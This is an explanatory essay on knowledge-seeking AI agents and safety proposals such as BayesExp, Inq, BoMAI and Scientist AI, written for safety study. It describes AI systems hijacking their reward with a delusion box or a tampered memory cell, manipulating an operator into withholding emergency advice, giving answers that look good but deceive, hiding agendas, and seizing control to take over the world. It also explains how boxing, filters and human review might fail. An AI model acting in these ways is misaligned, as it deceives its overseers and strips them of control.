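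*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes both kinds of objection to Musk's related idea of a truth-seeking AI. As evidence that developers cannot choose an AI's goals exactly, it recounts how xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". This is weak evidence about curiosity, because xAI had changed Grok's instructions, not trained it to value knowledge. The supplement's other objection, which does not depend on training methods, is that even an AI that valued truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are an inefficient way to produce truths.

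That objection may be too strong for a patient agent. Human history happens only once, so an agent that interfered with it could not also observe how it would have gone otherwise. If people behaved less naturally in captivity, an agent that wanted to study natural behavior would have a reason to leave at least some of them alone, as a careful naturalist does. This is the strongest argument for Musk's nature reserve, which could last as long as people kept doing things the agent could not predict.

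An agent's curiosity about people would protect their freedom better than their welfare. An agent that watched without interfering would have no reason to stop an epidemic, and might learn more by letting it spread. Even people's freedom would be limited, because the agent would only need them to act as though they were free. It could keep them in a convincing replica of their world if that were easier to observe. People have similarly kept chimpanzees in laboratories as well as in reserves. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* suggests that a curious AI might want to know the effects of different methods of torture.

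Musk has since named a goal that protects more than people's existence. He told *Tablet* magazine in December 2026 that an AI could aim to maximize the overall freedom of action of all humanity, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a different article from the October one with a similar headline. An AI with this aim would have a reason to leave people free even after it had nothing more to learn from them. But that reason would come from the added goal, which someone would have to define, and not from curiosity.

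## Keeping the search for knowledge within limits

As Hibbard objected, an agent that values only knowledge is too specialized for most of the work people want done. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) want a general AI that can solve any solvable task and that people can steer toward a particular one. People can't steer a pure knowledge-seeking agent this way, and even if it found the cure for a disease, it would have no reason to tell anyone.

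People could try to get a knowledge-seeking agent to work by offering it information. They might lock up an archive containing 10 bits of information and open it when the agent finished a job. But the agent would then have a reason to break into the archive whenever that was easier than doing the job, just as a reward-seeking agent has a reason to seize its reward signal.

Designers have therefore made information gain one part of a larger agent. Ideally, such an agent would do its task, leave the delusion box alone, and have no reason to accumulate resources or run destructive experiments.

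### Adding information to reward

The simplest combination adds the two goals together:

$$u=\text{reward}+\beta\times\text{information gain},$$

where $\beta$ is the amount of reward that one bit is worth. Suppose an agent has 100 steps left. A delusion box would give it a reward of 1 per step, or 100 in total. Honest work would earn 50 and also teach the agent the last 10 bits it can learn. If $\beta$ is 1, honest work is worth 60, so the agent uses the box.

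Raising $\beta$ above 5 makes honest work worth more than the box only if using the box keeps the agent from learning the 10 bits. In that case, with $\beta=6$, honest work is worth 110 and the box 100. But the box can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the percept unchanged, so the agent can collect the full reward and still use its ordinary actions to learn the 10 bits.

| Plan for 100 steps | Value if $\beta=1$ | Value if $\beta=6$ |
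|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 60 | 110 |
| Use the box and learn nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Overwrite only the reward and learn all 10 bits | 110 | 160 |

Overwriting only the reward beats doing the intended task by 50 for any $\beta$, because the agent learns the same amount either way. The agent would do the task only if that were a good way to learn. Raising $\beta$ makes it more willing to take risks for information without making it more willing to do the task. The mixture therefore brings back reward hijacking and keeps the knowledge-seeking agent's reasons to gather instruments and run harmful experiments.

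### Exploring when there is enough to learn

BayesExp and Inq, the reward-seeking agents from the previous section, don't count information as part of their utility. They differ in how they decide when to explore.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a version of BayesExp that follows the KL agent's best plan for a whole effective horizon whenever the expected information gain exceeds a falling threshold. Otherwise, it takes one reward-seeking step and checks again. As the threshold falls, smaller and smaller doubts are enough to make it retry the lever that AIXI gave up on in the earlier example.

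The agent explores less often over time because it has a limited amount to learn. If its prior has an entropy of 20 bits and the threshold stays at 0.1 bits, it can expect at most 200 bursts of exploration. If the threshold falls, there can be more bursts, but they still become less frequent.

BayesExp is asymptotically optimal only in a weak sense, meaning that the gap between its value and the best possible value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. An agent could meet this standard and still do badly at every square-numbered step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) forever, because those steps make up 1 percent of the first 10,000 steps, 0.1 percent of the first million, and a still smaller share after that.

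Inq has a stronger guarantee. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proves that, with probability 1, the gap itself shrinks to zero in every computable environment, including random ones. Earlier work had shown that no deterministic agent could achieve this. A randomized agent can explore less and less often without ever stopping. For example, if it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it explores about 7 times in the first 1,000 steps and about 14 times in the first million.

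Inq considers "expeditions" of every length. For each number of steps $m$, it finds the plan with the highest expected information gain, and it also keeps track of expeditions that it could have begun up to $m-1$ steps ago. It takes the next action of any one of these with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\times\text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. The fraction keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. There are $m$ possible starting points for each length, so the upper limits are 1/2 for all one-step expeditions together, 1/6 for two-step ones, 1/12 for three-step ones and so on, which add up to exactly 1. When Inq chooses none of the expeditions, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

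Inq completes an expedition only if it chooses to continue at every step. A particular three-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/36 at each step, so the chance of choosing it three times in a row is at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues justify this apparent waste by explaining that if an agent committed to long expeditions, its value would repeatedly drop sharply, which would break the stronger guarantee.

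The proof requires a prior with finite entropy, so Inq penalizes complicated environments slightly more than AIXI does. It also requires that the agent not plan further and further ahead as time passes. In tests on 10-by-10 mazes without traps, Inq earned about as much reward as BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent. On 20-by-20 mazes, Inq and BayesExp did equally well, and Inq beat Thompson sampling. The Thompson sampling agent often sampled a maze with a dispenser more than six steps away, beyond its planning range, and then moved at random.

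Neither guarantee limits how long learning may take. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) prove such limits for an agent that carefully combines reward-seeking with exploration in a very general class of environments.

Better exploration makes reward hijacking more likely. Suppose a delusion box is always available and gives a reward of 1 per step, while earning reward as intended averages 0.5. An agent that never used the box would forever fall short by an average of 0.5 per step. The guarantees for BayesExp and Inq rule this out, so the proof that Inq learns to do well also proves that it learns to hijack its reward in such a world. AIXI might never discover the box because it can stop exploring too early, but BayesExp and Inq lack this accidental protection. Cohen and colleagues proved that such agents eventually try everything, including the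 dangerous experiments described above.

### A sealed room and a human mentor

An agent can leave exploration to a mentor, as the one in the maze full of traps did. That agent is called Mentee, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. But it has a reason to hijack its reward.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe how this incentive could lead AIXI to take over the world. AIXI considers the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Since this is true, AIXI will probably come to believe it. If some plan would then let AIXI take control of the key and stop anyone from interfering, AIXI would find the plan and carry it out.

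Their alternative is BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and all remaining rewards in that episode are 0.

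BoMAI values only the reward in the current episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent expects a total reward of 60 from doing its task. If it persuaded the operator to leave after 20 steps and seize a power station on its behalf, it would get at most 20. The power station might increase its reward in later episodes, but BoMAI places no value on that reward.

Before each episode, BoMAI calculates how much it would expect to learn if a human mentor, who is not the operator, chose its actions. This includes information about the world and about how the mentor behaves. The mentor takes over with probability

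$$p=\min\{1,\ \eta\times\text{expected information gain}\}.$$

With $\eta=0.5$ and an expected gain of 0.4 bits, the mentor would take control 20 percent of the time. BoMAI uses information gain to decide when to explore, but the human mentor decides how, so the agent itself has no reason to build telescopes or dissect anything to gain information. Cohen explained in the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that an agent that chooses its own experiments "has to try killing everyone just to check" whether that brings reward.

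The probability $p$ that the mentor takes over an episode falls toward zero over time. An episode's expected information gain is at least $p$ times what the agent would expect to learn from the mentor, and therefore at least $p^2/\eta$. The expected gains from all episodes cannot add up to more than the entropy of the agent's prior, so the sum of all the $p^2$ must be finite. If the prior has 20 bits of entropy and $\eta$ is 0.5, the agent initially expects this sum to be at most 10, and so expects at most 1,000 episodes in which $p$ exceeds 10 percent.

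Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They conjecture that it will do far better than any human, because it draws every possible conclusion from what it observes.

### Whether BoMAI stays unambitious

The agent must also believe that the outside world cannot help it, and its experience may not show whether this is true. Suppose the computer stores each reward in a memory cell. The agent's reward could be defined as what the operator typed or as whatever the cell contains. If nobody has tampered with the cell, both hypotheses fit every past episode, but the second gives the agent a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that will later change the cell.

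Cohen and colleagues handle this with a special prior. Each hypothesis is a program with unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of memory cells during an episode. Each extra cell divides the program's starting weight by a constant. A program that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens needs to track only the room. A program in which outside events affect the current reward should need more cells. If it needs 30 more and the constant is 10, its starting weight is smaller by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>.

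"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves that, from some episode onward, BoMAI always plans with a program that gives it no reason to influence the outside world, with a probability that a large enough constant brings as close to 1 as desired. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true behavior, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate program that would give the agent such a reason needs more memory than the true one.

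The assumption about memory has only indirect support. Cohen and colleagues found that AI systems scoring above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks used more memory in larger environments. But this is a comparison between different tasks, while the assumption is about different explanations of the same room.

The guarantee also starts at an unknown time. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that long before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, the mentor can teach it that opening the door ends its reward. In the forum discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought safety in the limit was easier to prove than it sounded, if one assumed nothing went irreversibly wrong beforehand.

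Wei Dai pointed out in the same discussion that BoMAI could still hijack its reward inside the room by manipulating the operator. Dai also gave an example of how the rewards could distort its advice. If the operator described some symptoms and asked whether they needed emergency treatment, answering "yes" would make the operator leave and the agent would lose the rest of its reward, so it would answer "no". Cohen accepted that the operator must be able to judge and reward a task without leaving.

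Christiano objected that BoMAI would give "answers that look good to a human" but might not be good, and that its users would fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen and colleagues replied that a deceptive answer is not catastrophic, so people can keep adjusting the procedure. For example, they could ask for a proposal in one episode and the best argument against it in the next.

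That reply depends on the deception staying harmless after the operator leaves. BoMAI has no reason to plan a disaster outside, but a persuasive false answer could cause one by accident. The design reduces the agent's incentive to seek power, but the agent is still as willing as AIXI to accept a reward it has not earned.

### Understanding without acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that does not seek anything. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain a set of data and estimates how probable each theory is, and an inference machine, which uses these theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question.

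Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent must have intelligence, the ability to act, and goals to be dangerous. They keep the intelligence, limit the system's actions to giving probabilities, and try to remove its goals. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another. A program that learns to sort images from examples has no such preference, but acquires one if its designers count some kinds of image twice.

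Suppose that, given the available data, the world is equally likely to be environment A or environment B, as in the earlier example of the clean test. A knowledge-seeking agent would run the test to find out which it is. Scientist AI would answer "50 percent" and stop, because that is the correct answer given its data. More computing power would make its probabilities more accurate, but Scientist AI would still have no reason to collect data that would reduce its uncertainty.

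Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box to make its inputs predictable. It can do this because its actions affect the observations it will have to predict. During training, Scientist AI instead tries to explain a fixed set of data, and it can do better only by changing its own parameters. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system that maximized the accuracy of its predictions over the long run would have a reason to make the world more predictable.

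Even a system without goals can influence the world through its answers. Suppose publishing a forecast of a bank run would cause one, and publishing a forecast of calm would prevent it. Either forecast would come true if published, so accuracy can't determine which one to give. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if a machine deleted its answer before anyone read it. This question has a single correct answer, but the forecast may not hold once people read it.

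The system is also free to choose its answer when a question's premise is impossible. The probability of $Y$ given $X$ is the probability of both divided by the probability of $X$, so if $X$ is impossible, the formula gives 0/0 and any answer is consistent with the training. Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable.

One of the system's theories could contain an agent with a hidden agenda that predicts the data well until it has a chance to mislead people. Bengio and colleagues consider this unlikely because the agenda would require extra instructions, and 10 extra bits would make a theory 1,024 times less probable. They add that planning a takeover would use computing power the system needs for its predictions. But the agent might not need extra instructions. Wei Dai won $120, the largest prize for criticism of BoMAI, for raising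 the possibility that a short program could simulate aliens who predict accurately. Bengio and colleagues say this kind of threat needs more research.

### Who runs the experiments?

Science needs new data, so Bengio and colleagues bring back information gain. They would train a generator to propose experiments, more often choosing those likely to distinguish between the system's theories. To estimate an experiment's value, the system picks a plausible theory, simulates a result that the theory predicts, and calculates how much that result would change its beliefs. The average change over many theories and results is the KL agent's expected information gain.

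The generator samples experiments instead of always choosing the best. The three earlier experiments were worth 0.81, 1 and 2 bits. If the generator sampled in proportion to information gain, it would propose the 2-bit experiment only 52 percent of the time. People would then decide whether to carry out the proposal.

Information gain still doesn't account for harm. The experiment that keeps healthy people awake for a month would score as highly here as it does for the KL agent. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a second copy of Scientist AI as a filter, which estimates the probability that a proposal would cause harm and rejects the proposal if that probability is above some threshold. Because safety rules are often ambiguous, the filter considers several interpretations and can reject a proposal that violates any plausible one. A harmful experiment gets through only if both the filter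 and the people reviewing its decisions fail to stop it, whereas an agent that acts on its own has neither check.

The generator might also propose tampering with the instruments that measure its information gain. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such tampering from the experiments the generator can propose, and have the system treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

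Whether the generator proposes gathering resources also depends on how many steps ahead it plans. In the earlier 20-step example, watching yields 0.1 bits at the first step and building an instrument yields none, so a generator that scored single steps would never propose building one. If people asked for the most informative 20-step research program, the program would start by building two instruments. The plan would then reflect the incentive to gather resources, even though the system that wrote it had no goals of its own.

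In 2025, Scientist AI was still a research plan. Its probabilities are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computing power. A real neural network might never find the best theory, or might get its details wrong. Bengio and colleagues propose estimating these errors and making the filter stricter when they are large. As a first step, they want to adapt existing language models to serve as filters for other AI systems.

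They also warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. If an automated laboratory ran every proposed experiment that passed the filter and added the results to its next question, the laboratory and Scientist AI together would amount to a knowledge-seeking agent. Competing laboratories would have a reason to work this way, because human review takes time.
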